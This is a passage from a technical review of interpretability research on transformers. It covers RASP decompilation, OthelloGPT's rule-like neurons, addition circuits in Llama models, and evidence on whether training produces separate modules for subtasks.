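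Huang and colleagues attribute the method's failure on models that don't generalise to the models themselves, which probably rely on heuristics that no short program captures. But they accept that the method can also miss a program that is there. Part of the problem is that they require the program to match the model on long inputs too, including its mistakes. They therefore took six models that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and poor beyond 100, and required agreement only up to length 50. Three then passed, but the rewritten versions of the other three still agreed with the originals on almost no inputs once the factor was constant. So some models are readable on the inputs they handle well, even though they fail on longer ones.

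Exceptions also appeared among models that differed only in their random starting weights. In one task, finding the majority in each of three interleaved strings, two of ten models could be rewritten as programs although none generalised. In another, copying strings with unique pairs, all ten models generalised but only seven could be rewritten as programs.

For each task, Huang and colleagues tried 108 combinations of depth, number of heads, width, learning rate and dropout, and kept the model that generalised best. Even with well-chosen settings, only one of ten models generalised on a task that involved counting from one number to another. The score of eight out of eight therefore shows that training can produce a readable program for these tasks, but is weak evidence of how often this happens.

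A model can also become readable late in training. After 1,400 steps, the model that copies unique tokens was 99.9 per cent accurate on the lengths it had trained on and 81 per cent accurate on the longest inputs, but the method could not decompile it into a program. The method could decompile only the final version, which was 99 per cent accurate on the longest inputs.

All of these models are small, with at most four layers and 256 entries in the stream, and each learned a single task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. They suggest it might contain such programs for particular tasks, since induction heads also occur in language models, but they have not tested the method on them.

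### Two algorithms found by hand

Other groups have read algorithms from small transformers without RASP, and they check more than whether the algorithm's output matches the model's. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, trained a two-layer model to decide whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes a formula such as "(x or y) and (y or not z)" true. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the model was 99.76 per cent accurate.

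The first layer acts as a parser. At the second variable of each clause, the head attends mainly to the clause's two variables, and the residual stream at that position comes to represent the whole clause. The second layer collects the clauses and evaluates the formula. Only 34 of its 512 MLP neurons noticeably affect the answer, and all of them push it towards "satisfiable". Each responds to a different group of assignments that make the formula true, and strong activity in any one of them is enough to make the model answer "satisfiable".

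The model in effect tries every assignment, which works because five variables have only 32. Each extra variable would double that number, so the learned method is readable but would scale badly. Known algorithms for this problem stay fast on large formulas.

Palumbo and colleagues tested whether their description predicts the model's internal state at each stage, and whether the model still gives the same answer when the description's result replaces that stage. For the first layer, the description predicted the clauses correctly on every test formula, ignoring the order of the two variables within a clause. Replacing the layer with the description's result changed about 4 per cent of the model's answers.

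The 34 neurons were harder to describe. The researchers tried a simple account, in which a neuron is active if any assignment on its list works, and a more complex one based on decision trees:

| | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas where the predicted neuron state was wrong | 31% | 18% |
| Answers changed when the account replaced the neurons | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| The same, without raising the values of active neurons | 13.5% | 24.9% |

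The simple account described the neurons less accurately but preserved the answers better, so someone who checked only the output would have preferred it. The low error rates in the second row also depended on setting each active neuron well above the threshold for counting it as active.

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, studied a model that applies rules given in its prompt. The prompt might define A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and give "B S D = pink blue pink" as an example of the function S. The model then has to work out "A S B". They found the following steps:

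1. The model links each colour in the example to the position of its symbol. Pink belongs to the third symbol and blue to the first, so the function amounts to "third, first, third".
2. It links the new colours to positions in the question. Red is first and blue is third.
3. It applies "third, first, third" to the new colours and outputs blue, red, blue.

The model was 94 per cent accurate on new combinations of symbols and functions. To test their account, Tang and colleagues swapped the position information of the two symbols in the question, which should make the model swap the colours in its answer. The main output head moved its attention to the other colour, while a random shuffle of positions had no such systematic effect. But accuracy fell only to 76 per cent. The researchers attribute this to other heads that do the same thing, and removing any single head had little effect. The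 steps therefore describe only one of the model's routes to the answer.

A second model with more layers, fewer heads per layer and longer functions contained the same kinds of heads. However, accuracy dropped to chance when the function symbol moved from second place to first, as in "S A B". The model generalised to new combinations but not to a new order, which makes sense because its method depends on fixed positions.

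### Training on a single task

Each model in this section learned only one task, which may partly explain why it is readable. Adhikari (2025) argues in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* that large models have complicated circuits partly because they have to learn many tasks at once. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small used 26 heads to pick out the name that occurs only once in a sentence. Adhikari trained tiny models from scratch on a symbolic version of this task, in which the correct output for "John Mary Mary" is "John". A model with a single layer, two heads and no MLP solved it perfectly.

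With only one head, the model gave each name a probability of about 50 per cent. With two heads, the work was divided between them. The first head's output mostly points along the sum of the two names' vectors, and the second's along their difference:

(correct + incorrect) + (correct − incorrect) = 2 × correct

The incorrect name cancels out. The real heads are less tidy than this, as the second head's output also points partly along the sum.

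The comparison with GPT-2 is suggestive, but the two cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training on one task. GPT-2 processes English sentences with many names and wordings. Adhikari's models used six names in two fixed orders and trained on all 60 possible sequences, so their perfect score doesn't measure performance on new inputs. A fairer test would be to train the same architecture once on this task alone and once on many tasks.

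The evidence from the other models is mixed. Huang and colleagues' four-layer model for finding the most frequent character had far more capacity than it needed, yet it reduced to the same three-line program as the one-layer model. Tang and colleagues' model also learned only one kind of task, but it ended up with several heads for each step.

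## Structured tasks solved by many small rules

Huang and colleagues suspected that many of the transformers they couldn't turn into programs were relying on heuristics. OthelloGPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, is the best-studied example of such a model. The rules of Othello fit in a short paragraph, but researchers who examined the model's internals mostly found narrow rules about particular squares. Similar findings in language models have led researchers to dispute whether those models have an algorithm for addition.

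### The board inside OthelloGPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal if the new disc traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained OthelloGPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one token, such as "E3", and the model was given no information about the board's layout or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Memorising games can't explain this, because a second model trained without any games that opened with C5, a quarter of the game tree, still had an error rate of 0.02 per cent.

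Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board in the residual stream. They used probes, which are small classifiers, to predict whether each square is black, white or empty. Their best probes misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares, against roughly 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained transformer. To test whether the model uses this information, they edited the stream until the probe classified one square as a different colour. The model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

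These probes had a hidden layer. Simpler linear probes, which only take weighted sums, were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time because of how the discs were labelled. The model tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, so its encoding of a black disc switches every turn. With the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.4 per cent accuracy in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025). When Singh and colleagues deleted the directions those probes used and trained new probes, accuracy fell to 33 per cent, which is chance, so the stream at that layer has no second linear copy of the board.

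### Rules for single squares and lines

A probe can show that OthelloGPT represents the board, but not how the model computes it. The obvious method is to replay the game from the start, because each flip depends on earlier flips. That can take 60 sequential steps, and OthelloGPT has only eight layers.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found narrow rules in the model. One early neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule ignores who owned the discs on B4 and C4, so it sometimes fires when it shouldn't. When that happens, the model gets those squares right only in later layers.

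The rules are easier to catalogue in the later layers, which pick out legal moves. A move is legal if it completes a pattern of an empty square, a line of one or more opposing discs, and one of the player's own discs at the far end. The board has 1,036 such patterns. Lin and colleagues found neurons in layers 4 to 6 (counting from 0) that detect 75 per cent of them almost without error, and 91 per cent by a looser standard. Each neuron usually has a small effect. Removing one from layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 per cent on average. The pattern neurons in the last layer instead lower the probabilities of legal moves, possibly to even them out. Lin and colleagues call their report interim and don't rule out that the model also learned one compact algorithm.

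Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activity by asking up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. The branches that end in high activity become rules, such as "this square is empty, the next one is theirs and the one after that is mine". In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The others may need longer rules or take part in computations spread over many neurons.

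Replacing the well-described neurons with their trees left the model's predictions accurate, while replacing them with their average values did heavy damage. In a finer test, Singh and colleagues chose one line of discs that can make a given square legal and ablated only the neurons whose rules match that line. Outside the centre of the board, the results were:

| Effect on the move's probability | Chosen line makes the move legal | A different line makes it legal |
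|---|---|---|
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 34% of cases | 8% of cases |
| Falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The rules are therefore fairly specific. But in about two thirds of cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that there are other mechanisms they have not found.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied what happens when the model breaks the rules. They let it play 1,000 games by sampling from its predictions, and 885 were legal throughout. That is about one illegal move in 500, more than the earlier error rate suggests, at least partly because sampling sometimes picks an unlikely move. They also inserted illegal moves into real games. A linear probe on the stream could tell these from legal moves 89 per cent of the time. Another probe sorted moves into four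 categories with 78 per cent accuracy: legal, on an occupied square, trapping nothing, or legal only for the opponent. A third detector needed no examples of violations and used only how far the stream's vector moved between turns. It ranked a violation above a legal move 68 per cent of the time, where chance is 50.

The model's internal state reflects the rules of the game, but a large collection of pattern neurons could produce that result as easily as a compact algorithm could. Lin and colleagues had suggested that illegal moves might come from rare positions that the learned rules handle badly. Cao and colleagues did not trace the errors to particular neurons, which would have tested that suggestion more directly.

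### Addition in language models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, made a similar case about arithmetic. They gave Llama 3 8B and three other language models short problems such as "226 − 68 =". They treated heads and MLPs as nodes and found a circuit in which a few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. Its faithfulness was 0.96 on problems that the model gets right.

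About 200 neurons per layer, or 3,200 for each operation, were enough for high faithfulness. Many followed a simple rule, such as being active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180. Each rule slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit it. If one rule raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another those from 140 to 165, and a third those that end in 8, only 158 is raised by all three.

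Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of these neurons to a rule, although they counted a match when 60 per cent of the relevant problems overlapped. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between an algorithm and memorisation. In Pythia-6.9B, which has public snapshots from training, the collection grew gradually, and they found no sign that it had replaced a different mechanism.

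Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model represents the months as points on a circle, so one might expect it to rotate around that circle, as in the Clock algorithm. Instead it does the following:

1. It treats August as 8 and adds 6, which gives 14.
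2. Later layers convert 14 to February.

The addition happens at layer 18, and the model uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and plain sums. Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving part of the residual stream from one prompt to another. Moving it from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". When they moved it from the question about August into a plain sum, the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Across all transfers from months to sums, the output matched the prediction more than 60 per cent of the time.

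In the layer's MLP, 28 neurons, or 0.2 per cent of the total, perform most of this computation. They place the sum on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle of period 10, for example, 4, 14 and 24 share a point. Together the circles identify a single number, as the frequencies do in modular addition. Removing the 28 neurons cut accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86 per cent.

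### Whether the two findings conflict

Most of the observations are compatible. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that is active when a sum ends in 4 a heuristic, while Feucht and colleagues would call it part of the period-10 circle. The two groups also studied different amounts of the model, since the 28 neurons are in a single layer and the 3,200 are spread over sixteen.

Arora and colleagues help connect the two accounts. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, they searched for neurons whose effect on the answer depends on the sum's digits. In layers 19 to 31, they found neurons for every possible last digit, and noisier ones for the tens digit that may track the rough size of the sum. They found none for remainders after division by 3 or 7, which is reassuring because decimal addition does not use those remainders. Layer 18 may therefore compute the sum on circles, and later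 neurons may then use rules about its digits and size to turn it into an output token. None of these studies traced that second step in full.

The remaining disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that a heuristic can be one part of a sound method. In their example, Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 with one pathway that estimates that the answer is near 92 and another that determines that it ends in 5. Each pathway is crude, but together they give 95. This is a good objection to inferring from a model's use of heuristics that it has no algorithm.

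However, Queloz and Beckmann also call the 28-neuron circuit "truly general and reliable", which goes further than the evidence. Feucht and colleagues tested sums of numbers up to 100 in one model. Someone who knows the school method can add numbers of any length, but *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that training can improve a model's internal representation of remainders while its accuracy still collapses on longer numbers. Because carrying digits is hard even for leading models, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) questions whether the known addition circuits are faithful to what models do. The evidence best supports the view that Llama has a shared mechanism for adding fairly small numbers, made up largely of neurons with simple rules.

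### Readable parts and a readable whole

Research on these tasks can make a representation, a single rule or the whole computation readable, and these three achievements are easy to confuse. A representation is readable if a person can tell from it what the model has computed, such as the state of a board or a sum. A single rule is readable if a person can state when a neuron is active and what it does to the output. The whole computation is readable only if a person can describe how the parts combine, well enough to predict what the model will do on new inputs.

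| | OthelloGPT | Addition in Llama models |
|---|---|---|
| Readable representation | Yes, for over 99% of squares | Yes, the sum as positions on circles |
| Readable single rules | About 45% of neurons in layer 5 | 91% of the 3,200 neurons studied |
| Readable whole | No | Only the step at layer 18, and not perfectly |

People can infer the wrong computation from a readable representation. Llama represents the months in a circle, but it doesn't add months by moving around that circle. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) similarly found that language models with similar representations of numbers can differ in what they can do with those representations.

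It is harder to settle whether hundreds of clear rules amount to a readable graph. The best argument that they do is that a short description can generate a long list of rules. An Othello pattern needs two squares on the same line with at least one square between them. Counting both directions, each row has 42 such pairs, so the eight rows have 336. The columns also have 336 and the diagonals have 364, for a total of 1,036. One sentence therefore describes all the patterns that Lin and colleagues looked for. A reader commenting on their report pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also runs a long series of local checks, which could look like a mass of unrelated rules if they ran in parallel. A transformer has no loops within a single pass, so it may have to store a separate copy of the rule for each part of the board.

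The counterargument is that the learned rules aren't exact copies of one general rule. Some misfire, some cancel others, and the output depends on how strongly each one acts. Nikankin and colleagues found that problems the model got wrong had more matching rules, on average, than problems it got right, but those rules gave slightly less support to the correct answer. Someone who knew the rules but not their strengths would therefore have expected the model to do better on the problems it got wrong.

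In OthelloGPT, the rules for legal moves are close to complete and readable, because a short description covers the patterns and the decision trees can replace many of the neurons. For the earlier step of working out the board, Lin and colleagues have a circuit for whether a square is empty but only examples of the rules for who owns each disc. A stricter test would be to use the extracted rules to predict which of Cao and colleagues' 1,000 games contain an illegal move, and where.

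## Whether training gives separate subtasks separate parts

The transformers that learned to sort strings or play Othello each had one task, whereas a language model has many, most of which break down into subtasks. For example, to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, a model has to work out whether the subject is singular and whether the verb is singular. Training rewards only the final prediction, so it could produce a separate part of the network for each subtask or shared weights that handle them together. If the parts are separate, a researcher can study or remove one without understanding the rest of the model.

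### What counts as a separate part

A network is modular with respect to two subtasks, A and B, if it contains a part that meets two conditions:

- When the rest of the network is absent, the part performs A and fails at B.
- When the part is absent, the network fails at A and still performs B.

It is best to check removal in both directions. If removing a part harms A and spares B, A may simply be the harder task, so that any damage of that size would have hurt it first. Neuroscientists who study brain injuries therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage in one place impairs A and spares B, and damage in another place does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn this into a score:

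index = smaller of the two intended drops − larger of the two unintended drops

Negative results count as zero. If removing one part lowers accuracy by 40 points on A and 5 on B, and removing another lowers it by 10 on A and 30 on B, the index is 30 − 10 = 20 points, or 0.20.

This definition is stricter than two others in common use. One defines parts as clusters in the weights, meaning groups of neurons connected strongly to each other and weakly to other groups. But a cluster may not be specific to any one task. If one cluster processes the input and another produces the output, removing either would ruin performance on every task.

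The other looks for specialised neurons, which are active for A and quiet for B. Saha and colleagues show how this can mislead. They trained recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and are not transformers, on 11 simple tasks from cognitive science. They then compared two of the tasks, pointing away from a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. With one activation function (softplus), 74 per cent of the neurons specialised in one of the two tasks. With another (tanh), only 30 per cent did. The index depended on what the researchers removed:

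| Parts removed | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Perpendicular sets of directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Sets of directions at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network's neurons don't divide into modules, but some directions in its activation space are used for one task and not the other. To see how this can happen, suppose task A needs a number a, task B needs a number b, and two neurons hold a + b and a − b. Removing either neuron harms both tasks. But the neurons' sum is 2a and their difference is 2b, so deleting the direction (1, 1) removes a and leaves b intact.

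### Masks over the weights

In an early test of both conditions, *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained networks to pick the odd one out of four items, three of which followed a rule. One rule required a singular subject and a singular verb, as in "the farmer near the parent is old". A sentence could break this rule with a plural subject ("the farmers near the parent is old") or a plural verb ("the farmer near the parent are old").

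Once a network had learned the rule, the researchers froze its weights and trained a mask, a list of ones and zeros that keeps or deletes each weight. The training objective rewarded solving one subtask, such as checking the subject, and penalised every weight kept. They then tested the kept weights alone and the network without them, using some questions that depended on the subject and others that depended on the verb.

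BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, is the only transformer in the results, because a vision transformer never learned the puzzles well enough to test. The other networks were convolutional image models, which worked on puzzles with rules such as "one shape is inside the other and touches it".

In all 16 combinations of network, rule and subtask, the kept weights did significantly better on their own subtask than on the other one. Deleting them produced a significant difference between the subtasks in only eight. BERT-Small showed this difference in three of its four combinations, a higher share than the image models. In the eight combinations without a significant difference, the network either had another way of performing the subtask or lost both subtasks together.

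Even the positive results need caution. For each mask, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings and kept the one that gave the subnetwork whose removal best separated the two subtasks on a validation set. This selection favours finding modules. The grammatical subtasks were also unusually easy to separate, because the subject was always the second word of the sentence and a network could check it without using any grammar.

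More fundamentally, training a mask can create an ability that the network didn't use. Lepori and colleagues checked for this by masking untrained networks. For one image model, three of the six results were no better than those from the untrained networks.

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained a small transformer to translate English into Japanese. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" only ever described the direct object. When such a phrase described the indirect object instead, the whole model was right 47 per cent of the time. They then trained a mask on sentences of this new kind and found a subnetwork, already present in the weights, that was right 91 per cent of the time. This subnetwork relied partly on a method that ignored sentence structure, so its high score is not evidence of a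 purely grammatical module.

Pretraining seems to help language models develop separate parts for separate subtasks. Lepori and colleagues found such parts more reliably in BERT-Small when it started from weights already trained on ordinary text than when it started from random weights. Pretraining the image models made no clear difference.

### Groups of neurons in language models

To use masks, a researcher must name the subtasks in advance. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, started from groups of neurons instead and asked what each group was good at. They studied two language models, T5 and Switch Transformer. Some of Switch Transformer's MLPs are divided by design into "experts", only one of which runs for each token. T5 has ordinary MLPs, so the researchers grouped its neurons after training, using correlations between neurons, without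 changing the model.

The researchers measured how well each neuron's activity predicted the answers to 576 small yes-or-no problems. Some asked which of two meanings a word had, some whether a stated fact was true, and some came from standard language tests. Neurons that predicted answers well for one kind of problem tended to be in the same groups. For the language tests, 12 per cent of T5's groups had significantly more of the relevant neurons than expected by chance, compared with 0.7 per cent of randomly sorted groups. The proportional increase over random sorting was smaller for facts (21 against 6 per cent) and smallest for word meanings (34 against 25 per cent).

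Zhang and colleagues then added noise to the groups that best predicted the answers to four language tests. Adding noise to a tenth of the groups in the last four layers lowered average accuracy by nearly 30 per cent, to chance level. But accuracy also fell on five tests that had not been used to choose the groups, and the researchers did not check whether the model could still recall facts or distinguish word meanings. The experiment therefore shows that the groups are important to language tests in general, but not that they are separate from everything else.

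Zhang and colleagues also followed both models through training. The ranking of neuron groups by what they were good at settled after about 15 per cent of training, while the ranking of individual neurons took about 75 per cent. Random groups of neurons settled more slowly than the real ones, so averaging over many neurons can't fully explain why the groups settled earlier than individual neurons. They conclude that training forms a coarse structure first and fills in the details later.

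Later work supplies the missing check on other abilities. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they estimated which MLP neurons mattered most, took the top 0.1 per cent, and replaced those neurons' values with values from an altered version of the question. They then measured accuracy on every other task:

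| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is a double dissociation between whole domains in ordinary language models, where the parts are single neurons. Shared vocabulary could also explain the separation, since questions about social situations all mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues argue against this explanation using GPT-2, which represents the meanings of such words but can't do the reasoning. The same method separated language from everything else in GPT-2, but it did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

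The result is less informative about subtasks. Two tasks in the same domain shared an average of 12.9 per cent of their most important neurons, compared with 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. Most of the important neurons therefore still differ between, say, two grammar tasks. Han and colleagues also only tested the effect of removing neurons, so it is unknown whether the chosen neurons could perform a task by themselves.

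Li and Subramani found a similar specificity in smaller models. Removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's neurons did, depending on how they searched for the circuits. But as the opening section described, few of those neurons recur from one example of a task to the next, so the neurons for a task such as addition hardly form a module. In one model, Li and Subramani repeated the test on learned features, which a second network extracts from the model's activity. These were about as specific to a task as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples.

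### Circuits for related tasks

If training does produce modules, tasks that need the same step should share the part that performs it. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, looked for such sharing in a transformer with 58 million parameters that had learned ten operations on strings. Applied to A B C D, some of the operations give:

| Operation | Output |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
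| Echo | A B C D D |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |
| Reverse | D C B A |

The circuit for each operation was found by training a mask over the individual entries in the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, and replacing the entries outside the mask with averages. Every circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on its own operation well, scoring at least 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The copy circuit copied whatever the instruction was. When the instruction was to swap, its output agreed with the expected behaviour at 0.64 overall, because most tokens stay in place in a swap. On the tokens that should have changed, the score was 0.01. The circuits for echo and swap could also copy, and most of the copy circuit lay inside the other circuits. This is what one would expect if the model had a copying part that several operations use.

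The overlap between circuits is harder to interpret, because some would occur by chance. For most pairs, the shared entries made up 20 to 30 per cent of all the entries in the two circuits combined. The figure was 36 to 42 per cent among reverse, swap and shift, which all move tokens around. The largest circuit kept 39 per cent of the model's entries, and two random selections of that size would overlap by 24 per cent on the same measure. Smaller circuits would overlap less by chance, so the similarity among the three reordering operations is probably real, but the 20 to 30 per cent found for most pairs may not mean much.

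Mondorf and colleagues also merged pairs of circuits by keeping every entry that was in either one. The circuits for reverse and for repeat, which writes the string twice, both failed at echo, but the merged circuit got 78 per cent of echo strings right. This looks like modules combining, although it isn't obvious why repeating and reversing should together produce an echo. Merging also reduced accuracy in some cases. The reverse circuit reversed 96 per cent of strings correctly, but merging it with the swap circuit lowered that to 45 per cent. Parts that worked independently would not interfere so much. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that merging may instead push the model's activity towards a state in which it happens to perform a different operation.

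They didn't remove a circuit from the full model to see which operations survived. Unlike the evidence from Han and colleagues, theirs is therefore about what a circuit can do alone rather than what the model can do without it.

*CircuitTree* (2026) applies merging to speech rather than strings of symbols. Its method takes circuits for single speech sounds from a speech model and joins them into a system that transcribes syllables, although the individual circuits were not selected for that task.

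### Why training might favour separation

The best theoretical argument for expecting separate parts starts from the data. Suppose two hidden switches, each on or off, determine the next token in a sequence. To predict well, a model has to track the probability of each of the pair's four possible states. This generally takes three numbers, because the four probabilities sum to one. If the switches are independent, it takes only two, the probability that each switch is on.

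The saving grows quickly with the number of hidden parts, or factors. If factor n has dₙ states, the two ways of storing beliefs need these numbers of dimensions:

joint: (d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N) − 1
factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

A model needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions to represent a joint probability distribution over five factors with three states each, but only 5 × 2 = 10 to represent a separate distribution for each factor.

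The cheaper method loses nothing as long as every new token leaves the beliefs about the factors independent of one another. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, call a process conditionally independent if it has this property. Given the token that appeared, each factor's hidden state then changes by its own rule. In mathematical terms, the matrix that updates the joint state after token x is a tensor product of smaller matrices, one for each factor:

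T(x) = T₁(x) ⊗ T₂(x) ⊗ … ⊗ T_N(x)

One factor can still influence another through the tokens the model receives, because the condition concerns only what remains uncertain once those tokens are known.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from five such factors. At each step, the factors' five outputs determined one of 432 arbitrary tokens, so nothing about a token showed that it had five components. They counted how many directions in the residual stream accounted for 95 per cent of the variation. By this measure, a factored representation needs 10 directions and a joint one needs 135 rather than the full 242, because some of the joint dimensions vary very little.

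The untrained model used about 100 directions. The number fell below 10 early in training, then settled at 11. The main model's stream had only 120 entries, too few for the full joint representation, but lack of space doesn't explain the outcome, because a model with 480 entries gave similar results.

The researchers varied one factor at a time, holding the other four fixed, to see whether each factor had its own directions. The five factors needed a total of 14 directions when counted separately and 12 when taken together. The two numbers would be equal if the factors shared no directions, so the separation was nearly complete. This separation began in the token embedding, before any attention head or MLP had acted. The embedding had about 12 significant directions, the number needed to store the five outputs separately.

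### When the factors are not independent

Shai and colleagues then broke the independence by replacing some tokens with random ones. The input didn't show which tokens were genuine, and this uncertainty ties the factors together because a random token carries no information about any of them.

Suppose each of the two switches is equally likely to be on or off, and a token gives the state of both, but half of the tokens are random. After the token "on, on", there is a 62.5 per cent chance that both are on and a 12.5 per cent chance of each of the other three states. Each switch therefore has a 75 per cent chance of being on. A model that stored only those two probabilities would multiply them and get 56.25 per cent for both being on, which is too low. With these random tokens, the factored representation loses information that would improve predictions.

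At every level of noise, the transformers' residual stream collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. It stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise it gradually expanded later in training as the model recovered the missing information.

Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for factored representations, strong enough to override accuracy for a while. A simpler possible explanation is that separate beliefs about each factor capture most of what is useful for prediction, and models often learn the most useful things first. Either way, a transformer can represent things separately even when they aren't quite independent, which matters because hardly anything in ordinary text is fully independent.

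### From parts in the data to parts in the model

These results suggest an argument that trained transformers should be modular:

1. The data come from parts that are roughly independent of one another, given the text so far.
2. Training makes the model represent those parts in separate subspaces, which are sets of directions in the residual stream.
3. If two parts have separate subspaces, the model computes them separately.

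Shai and colleagues claim only part of this. They show the second step for data they built to satisfy the first, and they hope researchers will be able to trace information within and between such subspaces in larger models.

We don't know whether natural text has suitable parts. Grammar, topic and the writer's mood all affect the next word and can vary somewhat independently, but nobody has listed the factors of English or measured how far they depart from conditional independence. Shai and colleagues argue that large models have even more reason to factor, because a joint representation of everything in their training data could never fit. That is plausible, but it only establishes that models need some kind of compression, and the factors a model finds may not be ones a person would name.

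There is some direct evidence of separate subspaces in language models. Saha and colleagues searched models of up to 1.5 billion parameters for one subspace in which a sentence's nearest neighbours share its grammar and another in which they share its meaning. They found both. Assigning individual neurons to grammar or meaning worked far less well. Their experiments on language models measured only which sentences were close together. They describe the result in the abstract as a dissociation under ablation, but in the discussion they leave ablation in these models to future work.

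The weakest step is inferring separate computation from separate subspaces. A model can store information in separate subspaces and still process it with shared parts, because every head and MLP can read from the whole stream. In the earlier two-neuron example, the stream can hold a and b in separate directions both before and after a layer whose neurons hold a + b and a − b, yet deleting either neuron damages both numbers. Similarly, a single set of neurons could update the beliefs about all five of Shai and colleagues' factors.

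A network can also encode information in a clearly separate subspace that it hardly uses. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks to report either the motion or the colour of moving, coloured stimuli, depending on a cue. One direction in the network's activity predicted motion strength and another predicted colour, each explaining more than three quarters of the variance. The two directions were almost exactly perpendicular, but deleting either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

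In those networks, no pair of perpendicular subspaces passed the removal test, even with 50 dimensions each. Some 15-dimensional subspaces did pass, with an index of 0.28, but they were not perpendicular to each other. Someone who had looked only for perpendicular directions that predict the right quantities would have located the modules in the wrong subspaces. Similarly, Llama represents the months in a circle but doesn't use that circle to add them.

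The comparison is limited because recurrent networks reuse the same weights at every step, and because the two perpendicular directions were single lines that may have held only a small share of the relevant activity. Shai and colleagues' subspaces hold nearly all the variation in the stream, so deleting one would almost certainly ruin the predictions for its factor. That would show only that the predictions depend on the stored information. Showing that the computation is separate would require deleting heads, neurons or weights and finding that one factor's predictions get worse while the other four stay accurate. The five-factor transformers would be ideal for this test because the correct prediction for each factor is known exactly, but Shai and colleagues report only the geometry of the activity.

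### Superposition and shared components

Superposition is one of two features of real language models that count against the argument. The five factors needed about ten dimensions in a stream of 120, so there was plenty of room to keep them perpendicular. A stream of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 2,048 mutually perpendicular planes, and a language model may well represent more things than that. If it does, some of the subspaces can't be perpendicular to each other.

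A small overlap between two features' directions does little harm to the stored information. If the directions are 80 degrees apart, deleting one weakens the reading of the other by only 3 per cent. Overlap is a bigger problem in the components that do the computing. An attention head or MLP that handles hundreds of features belongs to the circuits of every task that uses any of them, even if the tasks have nothing else in common.

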